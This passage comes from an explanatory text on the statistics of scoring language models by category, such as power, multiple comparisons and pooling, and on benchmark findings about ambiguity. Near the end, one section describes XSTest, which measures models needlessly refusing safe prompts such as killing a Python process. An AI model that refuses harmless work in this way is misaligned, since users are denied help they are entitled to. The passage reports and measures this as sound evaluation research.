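Researchers can also correct the standard error directly. For every two results from the same group, they multiply the results' differences from the average score and add the product to the calculation. Suppose a test has 20 pairs, two from each of ten sentences, and a model gets both pairs right for six sentences and both wrong for the other four. The ordinary standard error is 11 points and the corrected one is 15.5, the same as for ten independent items. But Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on this correction still had too little coverage in small samples. Only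 a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy had the right coverage at all sample sizes.

A simpler solution is to score each sentence once, as correct only if the model handles all its readings, and apply the Wilson formula to the number of sentences. Scores will be lower because this test is stricter, but each sentence is a separate piece of evidence.

Nikas and colleagues put all the pairs from a sentence on the same side of the 80/20 split, so they never checked a pattern on a sentence they had used to find it. This keeps the results from looking better than they should, but it doesn't make the pairs independent.

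### Telling two categories apart

The right way to compare two scores is to calculate the uncertainty of the difference between them. People often check whether the scores' intervals overlap instead, which can mislead. If a model gets 80% of 200 items right in one category and 70% of 200 in another, the Wilson intervals are 74–85% and 63–76%. These overlap, but the difference is statistically significant, because the two scores are unlikely to be off in opposite directions by enough to create a 10-point gap.

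The same calculation shows how many items to collect. With true accuracies p₁ and p₂ and n items in each category, the standard error of the difference is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

A test at the 5% level reports a difference if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, which they call 80% *power*. For that, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

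n = 2.80² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 80% and 70% this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 items in each category. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| True accuracies | Items needed per category |
|---|---|
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 |
| 80% and 50% | 36 |

With 44 items in each category, a test would detect a real 10-point gap only 19% of the time. When it did, it would exaggerate the gap, because only observed gaps of at least 18 points would count as significant. Categories of that size are useful for finding gaps of about 27 points or more.

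Some comparisons need fewer items. Comparing a rare category with the rest of a large benchmark takes about 165 items from that category, because the score on the rest has almost no sampling error. Comparing two models on the same category can also take fewer, because both models face the same easy and hard items. Detecting a 10-point difference between them takes 7.84 × (d − 0.01) / 0.01 items, where d is the share of items that exactly one model gets right. This is again 290 items when the models' successes are unrelated, which makes d 38%, but only 149 when d is 20%.

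*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision, rather than the difference one hopes to find. A company that would switch models only for a 20-point advantage on scopal ambiguity doesn't need 290 items. The same work explains why repeated runs can't replace items. Averaging ten answers to each of 11 figurative items removes the variation between runs, but those 11 items may still be unusually hard.

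These numbers are a good reason not to divide a benchmark too finely. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test once its results are precise enough. Users choose how to group the items, and Pilditch warns that fine groups need more data while coarse ones can hide differences. The two-level tags described earlier would avoid this choice for AmbiEnt.

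### False alarms among many categories

Li and colleagues' taxonomy has eleven categories. If a researcher tests each one against the rest at the 5% level, and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. Comparing every category with every other takes 55 tests, which would produce nearly three false alarms on average.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With eleven tests, a result counts only if its p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance) is below 0.45%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) is a good example. It gives each group of patients a Wilson interval, compares the group with all the other patients, and applies the Bonferroni correction. Comparing a group with the other patients is better than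 comparing it with all patients, because the latter includes the group.

*Holm's method* gives the same protection and detects more. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/11, the next with 5%/10, and so on, flagging categories until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is more permissive. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the categories it flags, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than 5% × k/11, and flags the k categories with the smallest p-values.

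Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.3%, 0.48%, 1.2% and 1.8%, and the other seven are above 5%. Bonferroni flags one category, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. Benjamini–Hochberg is a sensible choice for deciding which categories to investigate further, since a false alarm wastes only some time. Holm is safer for a published claim that a model is weak at a particular type of challenge.

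Some researchers don't correct for multiple comparisons at all. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tests one main hypothesis on pooled data and treats the results for individual models as exploratory. This is reasonable if the main hypothesis was chosen before seeing the results, but it doesn't justify looking at eleven categories and writing about the worst. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing models, guards against such selective reporting by correcting for every comparison it runs, including those the user might not report.

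Correcting for eleven tests with the Bonferroni threshold raises the number of items needed per category from 290 to about 500. Such corrections also rely on the original p-values being right, which is doubtful for small groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found in simulations that the standard test was poorly calibrated for small groups of patients.

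### Why the worst category improves on its own

If a model's true accuracy is 70% in all eleven categories and each has 44 items, each score has a standard error of 6.9 points. The lowest of the eleven scores is, on average, about 59%, or 1.6 standard errors below the true accuracy. On 44 new items from that category, the model would score 70% on average.

A team that picked this category, trained the model on similar examples and then tested it on new items would see a gain of about 11 points even if the training did nothing. The team can check for this by running both the old and new models on the new items. If the old model also scores 70%, the improvement came from the choice of category.

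The lowest-scoring category usually really is one of the weaker ones, but its score is likely to be too low, and the likely error is larger when the category has fewer items. With 19 items per category instead of 44, the lowest score in this example would average about 53%.

### Pooling small categories

Researchers usually deal with groups that are too small by leaving them out or merging them into an "other" group, as *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) observes. *Partial pooling* keeps them in the breakdown but moves each score towards the average of all the categories. Small categories move further than large ones. *PEBS* (2026), which applies the method to individual human raters, gives the standard formula:

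pooled estimate = ω × category score + (1 − ω) × overall average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

V is the variance that comes from having few items, roughly a(1 − a)/n for a category with accuracy a and n items, and τ² is the variance of the true accuracies across categories. Researchers can estimate τ² by subtracting the average V from the variance of the observed scores. If the scores differ no more than they would by chance, the estimate is zero and every category is assigned the average accuracy.

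Suppose the average accuracy is 75% and the categories' true accuracies typically differ from it by 8 points, so τ² is 0.0064. For the category with 12 of 19 items right, V is about 0.0099 if calculated from that average. That makes ω 0.39 and the pooled estimate 70%, up from the observed 63%. A category with the same score on 259 items would have an ω of 0.90 and an estimate of 64%.

Pooling counteracts the tendency of the worst category to look too bad, and it usually makes the estimates more accurate as a group. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated medical trials with 25 groups of patients. Every version of partial pooling had a lower overall error than estimating each group separately. But the separate estimates had almost no systematic error, and their intervals contained the truth about as often as they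 should. Stronger pooling increased the systematic error and made the intervals miss the truth more often. In three of the scenarios, when pooling was so strong that every group was given the overall average, the 95% intervals for the worst-affected group contained the truth only 2% to 39% of the time.

Pooling makes estimates worse for unusual categories. If the true accuracy on syntactic ambiguity were 50%, the pooled estimate from 19 items would average 65%, making a serious weakness look mild. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the general rule that pooling is most likely to hurt when a group's own estimate is already precise or its true value is far from the average. In this example, pooling would increase the expected error for any 19-item category whose true accuracy was more than about 17 points from 75%.

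Pooling is a poor choice when the purpose of the breakdown is to find weaknesses. Pooled estimates are better suited to predicting scores on new items or ranking categories of very different sizes, and even then they should be reported with the raw score, its Wilson interval and the number of items. Pooling also doesn't correct for other differences between categories, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out. If the syntactic items are longer than the rest, the pooled score will still partly reflect their length. Testing more items is the only way to tell whether a small category with a low score is truly weak.

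## What breakdowns by ambiguity type have found

Researchers who score models separately on each type of ambiguity disagree about which type is hardest, partly because they define a correct answer differently. In some studies, the share of ambiguous sentences also varies by type, so a model that calls every sentence ambiguous can score well on one type and badly on another. Studies more consistently find that models choose one reading and answer based on it, even when they would call the sentence ambiguous if asked.

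### Four kinds of right answer

Suppose a user asks a database for "writers and editors who have work-for-hire contracts", where the contracts may apply to both groups or only to the editors. A good response could do any of the following:

- *Detect*: state that the request is ambiguous.
- *List*: give both readings, with an answer for each.
- *Ask*: find out from the user which reading is right.
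- *Choose*: pick the likelier reading and answer that.

The best response depends on the use. A lawyer checking a draft contract wants to know about every ambiguity, whereas someone chatting on a phone would soon tire of questions about unlikely readings. The response a test asks for also affects which types of ambiguity look hard. If a model always took idioms such as "the big picture" figuratively, idioms would look easy on a test that asks for the right reading, because the figurative one is usually right, but hard on a test that also requires the literal reading.

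In the first results on AmbiEnt, from 2023, GPT-4's score depended heavily on the measure. Liu and colleagues asked it to write out the readings of ambiguous sentences and label each one. Crowdworkers accepted its answers for 32% of 50 items (Wilson interval 21% to 46%), compared with about 90% for AmbiEnt's own rewrites. When GPT-4 only had to judge statements about what a sentence could mean, it was right 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it contradicted itself by agreeing that the sentence might mean either one, that it could *only* mean the first, and that it could *only* mean the second.

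Another test measured the models' predictions without asking them questions. A model passed if, after reading the ambiguous sentence, it gave higher probability to continuations suited to each reading than to continuations of a similar sentence with one noun changed. FLAN-T5, an older Google model, passed for 81% of sentences, the highest rate among the four models on which the researchers could run this test, although it had written no acceptable set of readings. Liu and colleagues did not report any of these results by type.

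### Answering yes or no

The simplest way to compare types is to ask a model whether each sentence is ambiguous. *Trick or Neat* did this in 2025 with AmbAdv, a set of 1,529 sentences that the researchers made by altering 40 originals. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" stays ambiguous if "binoculars" replaces "telescope", but not if "dress" does, because nobody looks through a dress. Four small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, had the following accuracies, averaged over eight wordings of the prompt:

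| Model | Syntactic | Lexical | Phonological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 43.6% | 49.1% | 78.1% |
| Mistral | 36.0% | 40.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 46.2% | 36.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma | 52.5% | 26.8% | 24.7% |

Phonological ambiguity looks much easier than the other types for three of the models, but accuracy on a yes-or-no question depends on the mix of ambiguous items, where the correct answer is "yes", and clear items, where it is "no". A model that always gives the same answer has an accuracy equal to the share of items for which that answer is correct.

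Gemma answered "yes" to almost everything. It scored exactly 53.1% on the syntactic set under six of the eight prompts, and exactly 26.7% on the lexical set under six, so these are probably the shares of ambiguous sentences. If so, always answering "no" would have scored 47% on the syntactic set and 73% on the lexical set, and Qwen did worse on both. The published counts also imply that at most about a quarter of the phonological items are ambiguous, so always answering "no" would score roughly 75% on them. Qwen's 78% may therefore reflect little more than a tendency to answer "no".

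The phonological task also differed from the others. The models were given two sentences, such as "The stuffy nose is annoying" and "The stuff he knows is annoying", and one of the prompts was "Could these two sentences sound alike but have different meanings?" For the other types, they were given one sentence and had to find a second meaning themselves.

Prompt wording sometimes affected scores more than ambiguity type did. Qwen's lexical score ranged from 31% to 62% across the eight prompts, while its average lexical and syntactic scores were less than 6 points apart. Mistral's phonological score ranged from 18% to 82%. Only Qwen's phonological lead was larger than the variation between prompts, since its lowest phonological score (75%) was higher than its best score on either of the other types.

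The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal states of Llama 3 and Gemma that separated ambiguous from clear sentences with over 90% accuracy. They concluded that the models contain information about ambiguity but do not use it in their answers. However, the classifier's only data were 142 variants of the telescope sentence. It may have learned to tell optical instruments from other objects, which would not help with other syntactic ambiguities.

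CLAMBER, the 2024 benchmark of ambiguous queries, has a similar problem with its mix of items. Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), three versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. With two worked examples in the prompt, ChatGPT scored between 63% and 69% on the four categories of missing details and 51% on unclear pronouns. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it was good at recognizing missing details. But those categories have 200 ambiguous queries and 800 clear ones, so calling every query clear would have scored 80%. The pronoun category has 200 of each, so the same answer would have scored 50%.

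The lexical category also has 200 of each, so its scores can be compared with those for pronouns. All five models scored higher on word meaning (53% to 72%) than on pronouns (49% to 51%). This is the clearest difference between types in any of the yes-or-no tests, although the two sets of sentences may also differ in other ways.

Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) found similar results for Chinese in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*. They built a set of 5,712 phrases and sentences covering 18 grammatical structures that can be ambiguous, and tested twelve models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. Only two models beat the 58% that always answering "no" would have scored. No model beat always answering "no" on CHAmbi, an older Chinese dataset in which two-thirds of the sentences are clear. Larger and newer models were not reliably better.

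Having to answer in one word caused part of the problem. When the models could reason step by step first, most gave a better balance of "yes" and "no", though their overall accuracy often fell. Qwen3-32B's reasoning showed why it made mistakes. It sometimes saw only one reading, and it sometimes called a clear sentence ambiguous because a word in it was abstract. With a phrase that could mean "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery", it described both readings correctly, decided that the first was more natural, and answered that the phrase was not ambiguous. It might have received full marks for the same reasoning on a test that asked it to choose between the readings.

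### Listing the readings

AMBROSIA, the benchmark of database questions, requires a model to write a separate query for each reading. Saparina and Lapata told models in 2024 that questions might be ambiguous and broke down the results of the best one, Llama 3 70B. They also gave it a clear version of each reading, which makes it possible to separate trouble with ambiguity from trouble with writing the query:

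| Type | Correct queries found, ambiguous questions | Correct queries found, clear versions | First figure divided by second | Ambiguous questions with every reading found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 41.5% | 90.4% | 0.46 | 2.9% |
| Vagueness | 35.6% | 69.4% | 0.51 | 4.6% |
| Attachment | 12.7% | 24.0% | 0.53 | 0.3% |

Saparina and Lapata call attachment the most challenging type, and it has by far the lowest score on ambiguous questions. But Llama also failed on three-quarters of the unambiguous versions of these questions. Attachment questions often need a query that joins two lists, and their databases come in four layouts, compared with one for scope. The low score therefore mostly reflects how hard the queries are to write.

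The ratio in the fourth column is a better guide to the effect of ambiguity. If a question has two readings and the model always writes a query for only one, with its usual skill, it will find half as many correct queries as on the clear versions, a ratio of 0.5. The ratio would be somewhat lower for vague questions, since some have three readings. All three types are close to these values, so Llama nearly always stopped after one reading.

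Llama also tended to give the same interpretation each time. For attachment questions, 98% of its correct queries applied the description to both groups, such as writers and editors. For scope questions, 84% treated each item separately, for example by listing each gym's own activities. If most users shared these preferences, they would be harmless, or even helpful, in a test where the model must choose one interpretation.

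Models have become much better at this task, especially with training. Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Probing Ambiguity* that a model with 235 billion parameters, given only a prompt, found 46% of the correct queries for AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions. IntentRL, a model trained on the benchmark, found 82%. Llama 3 found 31% in 2024, on a larger selection of questions. Yin and colleagues give no results by type, so it isn't clear whether models still do worst on attachment ambiguity.

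Their own system, AIR, uses a general-purpose model without extra training. It prompts the model once for the most likely reading of a question and again for a different one, and keeps both only if their queries return different results. They compared AIR, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with IntentRL on 440 questions, of which 131 were ambiguous. With the full database available, IntentRL found 85% of the correct results and AIR found 82%. But IntentRL writes five queries for every question, even a clear one, and it gave exactly the right set of results for only 20% of questions, compared with 49% for AIR. IntentRL is therefore preferable only if spurious readings aren't penalised.

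### Clear and unclear pronouns

Tests of detection are most informative when they include matched clear items. Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *CORRECT-DETECT*, used 1,930 sentences about pairs of people, 962 with a pronoun that clearly favours one person and 968 with a pronoun that doesn't. For example, "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him" is unclear because the client could have bored either man. The sentences fall into four categories. The table gives accuracy on the clear ones when the models saw only the sentence and a question about it, along with results from people who had longer instructions:

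| Category | Clear example | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun is the subject of a reported event | "Matthew told Joshua that he rewarded the client" | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| Pronoun is the object of a reported event | "William told Joshua that the saleswoman visited him" | 96% | 89% | 83% |
| Cause | "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question" | 99% | 97% | 79% |
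| Transfer | "Matthew wrote Joshua a short poem before he invited him …" | 72% | 75% | 67% |

Transfer sentences, in which one person gives or sends something to the other, were hardest for both models and people. This suggests that some of the "clear" transfer sentences are not very clear.

The order of the other categories depends heavily on the prompt. When Llama received the same instructions as the people, which allowed answers such as "probably" and "mostly ambiguous", its accuracy on object pronouns fell from 96% to 23%, its lowest for any category. GPT-4o did worst on subject pronouns, at 29%, when the researchers asked it directly whom the pronoun referred to.

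The main results combine all four categories. With the plain question, GPT-4o was right about 88% of the clear sentences but detected only 23% of the unclear ones. When instructed to answer "Ambiguous" if the question was ambiguous, it detected 83% of the unclear sentences, but its accuracy on the clear ones fell to 42%. With the prompt "Wait, can the ambiguity here be resolved given the context you have?", detection rose to 99.6% and accuracy fell to 5%, as might be expected from a question that presupposes ambiguity. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did no better than GPT-4o when instructed to answer "Ambiguous", with 73% detection and 42% accuracy.

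A model that says "ambiguous" more often will catch more unclear sentences and get fewer clear ones right, even if its understanding hasn't changed. Averaging the two scores is a simple check on whether a model can tell the two kinds of sentence apart. A model gets 50% if it calls everything ambiguous, or if it resolves every clear sentence but never notices an unclear one. GPT-4o's best average under any prompt was about 64%, so it could distinguish them to some extent.

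People averaged 78%, but they were scored more leniently than the models. "Probably Chloe" counted as correct on a clear sentence if Chloe was the right person, and as detecting the ambiguity in an unclear one. Someone who picked the right person in every clear sentence and always said "probably" would have had a perfect score on both kinds of sentence. The models had to choose between a name and "ambiguous" in the prompts that produced the trade-off.

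Shore and colleagues give detection rates only for the four categories combined, so their study can't show which kind of unclear pronoun models miss most. They also tried two of the prompts on 62 pairs of items from AmbiEnt. With one prompt, GPT-4o flagged 83% of the unclear pronouns but none of the ambiguous AmbiEnt items. A prompt that works for one type of ambiguity may therefore fail on others.

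### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Users rarely ask whether their own question is ambiguous, so what a model does unprompted matters more in practice. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions that people had typed into a search engine, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who was the president?" is ambiguous because it doesn't give a year. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, the models recognised between 15% (GPT-4) and 80% (GPT-4o) of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, no model requested clarification on more than 4.9% of them.

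The recognition of ambiguity is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, along with 65% of the questions rewritten to spell out a single reading. Claude Sonnet best separated ambiguous questions from clear ones, flagging 55% of the ambiguous questions and 30% of the clear ones. (The paper mostly gives its version as 3.5, but one table lists 4.5.) The low rate of asking is also partly due to the prompt, which told the models to answer directly.

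The models rarely asked clarifying questions, and those they did ask were poorly targeted. Claude Haiku asked most often, but slightly more on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones (4.9%). When the researchers added relevant Wikipedia passages, these rates fell to 0.5% and 2.4%. Haiku's questions were then better targeted, but it was also less likely to ask when it should have.

Su and Cardie's breakdown by type covers the models' explanations rather than their accuracy. They used GPT-5 to sort the reasons models gave for calling a question ambiguous, then compared the mix with human reasons. Models cited people or things that share a name more often than humans did, and cited "scope" less often. Scope here means the level of detail, such as whether "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is about continents or single battles. AMBROSIA uses the term differently, so the two sets of results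 for scope can't be compared.

In a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, people judged only 53% of ChatGPT's clarifying questions helpful, even with the best prompt. The failures varied by type of ambiguity. When a query lacked a detail, the unhelpful questions were mostly about the wrong detail. When a query had unclear wording or mentioned unfamiliar things, the unhelpful questions were mostly too vague or asked for something the user had already said.

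### Looking for ambiguity in translations

Mo and colleagues also tested models without asking about ambiguity at all. They had each model translate a Chinese sentence into English 50 times and grouped the translations by meaning. If p_i is the share of translations in group i, the spread of meanings is

−Σ p_i × ln p_i

which is 0 when all the translations mean the same thing and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings. They paired each ambiguous sentence with a similar clear one and counted how often the ambiguous one had the larger spread.

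Incomplete sentences and unclear references had the lowest counts of the types in CHAmbi, but that doesn't mean models are worst at them. A translator can keep an unclear "he" as "he" or leave a missing detail out, so the English stays ambiguous and the spread doesn't grow. The method works better for structures such as a Chinese phrase that means either "protect the owner's cat" or "the cat that protects its owner", because the translator has to choose one meaning in English.

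On that phrase, Qwen2.5-7B without chat training gave the first meaning in 42% of its translations and the second in 40%. The chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B always gave the second meaning, and the chat version of Qwen3-14B always gave the first, so someone reading any one chat model's translation would not learn that another reading existed. On average, both the spread and the difference between ambiguous and clear sentences were smaller after chat training.

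### What recurs across the studies

Models tend to settle on one reading in database queries, search questions and Chinese translations, under three different measures. They do this across types of ambiguity, which suggests a general tendency rather than a weakness in one area such as grammar. IntentRL's results show that training can largely remove the tendency for a particular task.

Studies do not agree as closely on which type is hardest. Pronouns are the best candidate, because all five models in CLAMBER scored close to chance on them. The pronoun results in *CORRECT-DETECT* are similar, but both studies took their sentences from AmbiCoref, a dataset generated from templates, so if the templates are unusual, both results are affected. GPT-4o could also detect most of the unclear pronouns once the prompt mentioned ambiguity, but it had difficulty telling them from the clear ones.

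None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, and most of the results by type come from models that are two or more years old. These results are better evidence about how to score ambiguous items than about what is difficult for current models. A new breakdown should use several prompts, report results on ambiguous and clear items separately for each type, and state the score that would result from giving the same answer to every item.

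### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Ambiguity can also make a model refuse a reasonable request. "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" may decline to help. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) tests for such needless refusals with 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. One type consists of homonyms, like the "kill" example, and another of figurative language. Others have little to do with ambiguity, such as questions about historical events or the private lives of fictional characters.

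Breaking down refusals by type helps developers decide what to fix. A model that mainly refuses prompts containing homonyms is probably reacting to single words, whereas one that refuses questions about fictional characters may be applying a privacy rule too broadly. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, like the clear sentences in the pronoun test, because a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts.

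With 25 prompts per type, the results can reveal only large differences. If a model refuses 5 of the 25 homonym prompts, the Wilson interval for its true refusal rate runs from 9% to 39%.

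## Testing whether the phenomenon causes the errors

A model can score low in a category for reasons other than the phenomenon the category is named after. To explain the errors, researchers have to compare items that differ in that phenomenon and in as little else as possible.

### What else differs between categories

A *confounder* is another property that differs between categories and could explain the gap in their scores. Length is one of the easiest to measure. In *Too long; didn't solve*, Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026) gave five models 607 new mathematics problems, and the models failed more often on the longer ones. They estimate that doubling a problem's length is associated with about 8 more failures per 100 attempts. A category whose problems are twice as long as the rest could therefore score about 8 points lower even if its topic were no harder. They treat the link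 as descriptive, because longer problems may also involve harder mathematics.

Categories can also differ in how much knowledge they require. In Su and Cardie's experiment, GPT-4.1 answered 68.7% of the clear questions correctly and 53.2% of the ambiguous ones. It answered 55.0% correctly when the ambiguous questions were rewritten to spell out a single reading. Removing the ambiguity closed only 1.8 points of the 15.5-point gap, so the ambiguous questions may have been about more obscure facts.

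Raw scores can mislead when categories have different chance levels. Suppose a model scores 55% on yes-or-no items and 45% on items with four answer options. Guessing would score 50% on the first and 25% on the second. Adjusting for chance as in Cohen's kappa gives (55 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 10%, for the yes-or-no items and (45 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 27%, for the others. The model therefore does worse on the yes-or-no items, even though its raw score there is higher. Wrong tags and a model's habit of giving the same answer can also distort the comparison.

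Psychologists have a similar problem with personality tests, which measure something nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues borrow the psychologists' term *construct validity*, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

### The Winoground re-analysis

The best-known case of researchers checking a benchmark for confounders involves *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which tests whether models that handle both images and text understand word order. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The model rates how well each caption fits each image. An item counts toward the text score if the model rates the right caption higher for both images, toward the image score if it rates the right image higher for both captions,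 and toward the group score if it does both.

Guessing earns the group score on one item in six, because the two correct pairings must get the two highest of the four ratings, and there are six ways to choose two out of four. People earned it on 85.5% of items, and CLIP, a widely used model from 2021, earned it on 9.5%. The obvious explanation was that models use which words appear in a caption but not their order.

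Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, looked for other explanations by reading every item. One of them took 29 pages of notes, and the team turned the recurring patterns into six tags. The same person then tagged all 400 items, the others checked the tags, and they settled disagreements by discussion. An item could have several tags:

| Tag | Items | Why the item is a poor test of word order |
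|---|---|---|
| Non-compositional | 30 | A shared word means something different in each caption, as in "fishing for compliments" |
| Ambiguously correct | 46 | A caption fits both images, or doesn't quite fit either |
| Visually difficult | 38 | An essential detail is small, blurred or in the background |
| Unusual image | 56 | The image is unrealistic or very odd |
| Unusual text | 50 | The wording is awkward, as in "the water rests below the sail" |
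| Complex reasoning | 78 | The item needs extra knowledge, such as the French word for "hot" |
| No tag | 171 | |

CLIP scored zero on both the image score and the group score for the 38 visually difficult items. Many such models work with low-resolution images, so the essential detail may not have been visible. The zero is only moderate evidence of this, because more than half of the items also have another tag, and because CLIP at its overall rate would have earned the group score on just three or four of them and would have missed all 38 about 2% of the time. But if the detail is missing from the model's input, the model will fail however well it handles word order, so these items are a poor test of that ability whatever CLIP scored.

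When people also do poorly on a set of items, the items or the answer key may be at fault. Thrush and colleagues had tagged a few items themselves, including some with captions that aren't meant literally. People earned the group score on only 41% of the nonliteral items, compared with 93% of the items with drawings or other symbolic images.

Diwan and colleagues still concluded that the models' failures were meaningful, mainly because scores were also low on the 171 items without a tag. CLIP beat chance on all three scores only for the non-compositional items, which don't test the intended ability. The team also checked whether two other models, UNITER and LXMERT, had failed only because they hadn't been trained on the task. They trained small classifiers on 300 of the items to pick the right match from the two models' internal representations, but the classifiers did little better than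 guessing on the other 100.

A further experiment tested whether the captions were too similar for the models to distinguish. Diwan and colleagues automatically paraphrased each caption in up to nine ways, for example by replacing words with synonyms or translating the caption into German and back. Using the internal representations of UNITER and LXMERT, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the paraphrases of one caption from those of the other more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 20% for random groupings. The models therefore represented the two captions differently. But using the paraphrases in the main test raised the group scores by at most one point. The researchers concluded that the difficulty is probably connecting the text to the image rather than understanding the text.

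The evidence for this is weaker for CLIP, since the same kind of classifier succeeded only 3.5% of the time, and a more flexible one beat chance by only about 10 points. LXMERT had a more basic problem matching captions to images. When it searched all 800 images for the one that matched a caption, the right image was in its top ten only about a quarter of the time, compared with 81% for CLIP, so LXMERT's Winoground score probably has little to do with word order.

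The scoring rule also affected the results. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) gave credit whenever the two correct pairings had a higher total rating than the two wrong ones. This raised GPT-4.1's score from 69.75% to 91.38% and that of the much smaller SigLIP-B16 from 10.25% to 67%. But guessing scores 50% under this rule, and the human score of 85.5% comes from the stricter one, so GPT-4.1's 91% doesn't show that it is better than people. The new rule also assumes that each caption belongs to exactly one image. That should help with the 46 ambiguously correct items, some of which make sense only when both pairs are considered together.

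### Comparing each item with a clear version

Reading every item can reveal likely confounders, but it can't measure how much each one matters. Minimal pairs are better for this. Suppose a benchmark has two types of ambiguity, with 100 items each, and every item also has a rewrite that removes the ambiguity. A model scores as follows:

| | Ambiguous version | Clear version | Cost of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
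| Type A | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| Type B | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

Teaching the model to handle ambiguity would help much more with type A than with type B, even though the model scores lower on the ambiguous versions of type B. It also fails 40% of the type B items when they are clear, so most of its errors on type B have another cause.

The uncertainty depends on how many items change result between versions. If d is the share of items that the model gets right in exactly one version, and Δ is the difference between the two scores, the standard error of that difference is

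√((d − Δ²) / n)

Suppose that in type A the model gets 28 items right only when they are clear and 3 only when they are ambiguous. Then d is 0.31, the standard error is 5 points, and the 95% interval for the drop in accuracy caused by ambiguity is 15 to 35 points. If the corresponding numbers for type B are 12 and 7, the interval is −3 to 13 points, so ambiguity may have no effect there. The difference between the two drops is 20 points, with an interval of 7 to 33 points, which is enough to conclude that ambiguity lowers accuracy more in type A.

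Researchers could use AmbiEnt's rewrites as the clear versions, but they have to score both versions in the same way. If they ask for one NLI label and accept either of two for the ambiguous version, a random guess is right two times in three, compared with one time in three for the rewrite, which has one correct label. Ambiguous items would then appear easier. Researchers can avoid this by asking whether each of the three labels is possible, since random yes-or-no answers would all be right one time in eight for either version.

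The main weakness of minimal pairs is that a rewrite usually changes more than the ambiguity. The rewrite tends to be longer and more awkward, and it may require different knowledge. In Su and Cardie's data, eight of the ten models scored lower on the rewrites than on the ambiguous originals. When asked "Who played Annie?", a model can name the best-known actress, but the rewrites also ask about less famous versions. Questions with many readings also have many rewrites, so they count for more in the average. These figures therefore can't show exactly how much ambiguity lowers scores.

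Several controls can narrow down the cause. *Garden-path sentences* lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", "the dog" first seems to be what the boy washed. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) pairs each such sentence with four controls. One adds a comma after the verb. Another changes the second half so that the boy does wash the dog. The other two replace the verb with one that can't take an object, such as "slept", with and without the comma. Comparing these last two shows the effect of a comma when there is no ambiguity to remove. If adding a comma raised accuracy by 20 points in the garden-path sentences and by 4 points in these, 16 points of the gain would be due to removing the ambiguity.

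### Contrast bundles

A *contrast bundle* contains several versions of the same item, and the model passes only if it gets every version right. In CondaQA, a test of negation, each bundle has one question about four versions of a Wikipedia passage, the original and three edits. In one original, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. The *scope edit* changes what the negation applies to, so that only the car survives. The *paraphrase edit* expresses the negation in different words, and the *affirmative edit* reverses it.

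Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, whose main subject is model-written versions of such tests, report these results on the human-written CondaQA:

| What has to be correct | o3-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 72.4% | 91.9% |
| Original and paraphrase edit | 69.6% | 93.6% |
| Original and affirmative edit | 56.9% | 88.2% |
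| Original and scope edit | 55.5% | 86.5% |
| All four passages | 45.9% | 81.6% |

OpenAI's o3-mini gets 72.4% of the original items right but fewer than half of the full bundles. This 26.5-point drop doesn't measure the effect of negation, because getting four answers right is harder than getting one right, whatever the topic. If the model's results on the four passages were independent, each with that 72.4% chance of success, it would pass only 27% of the bundles.

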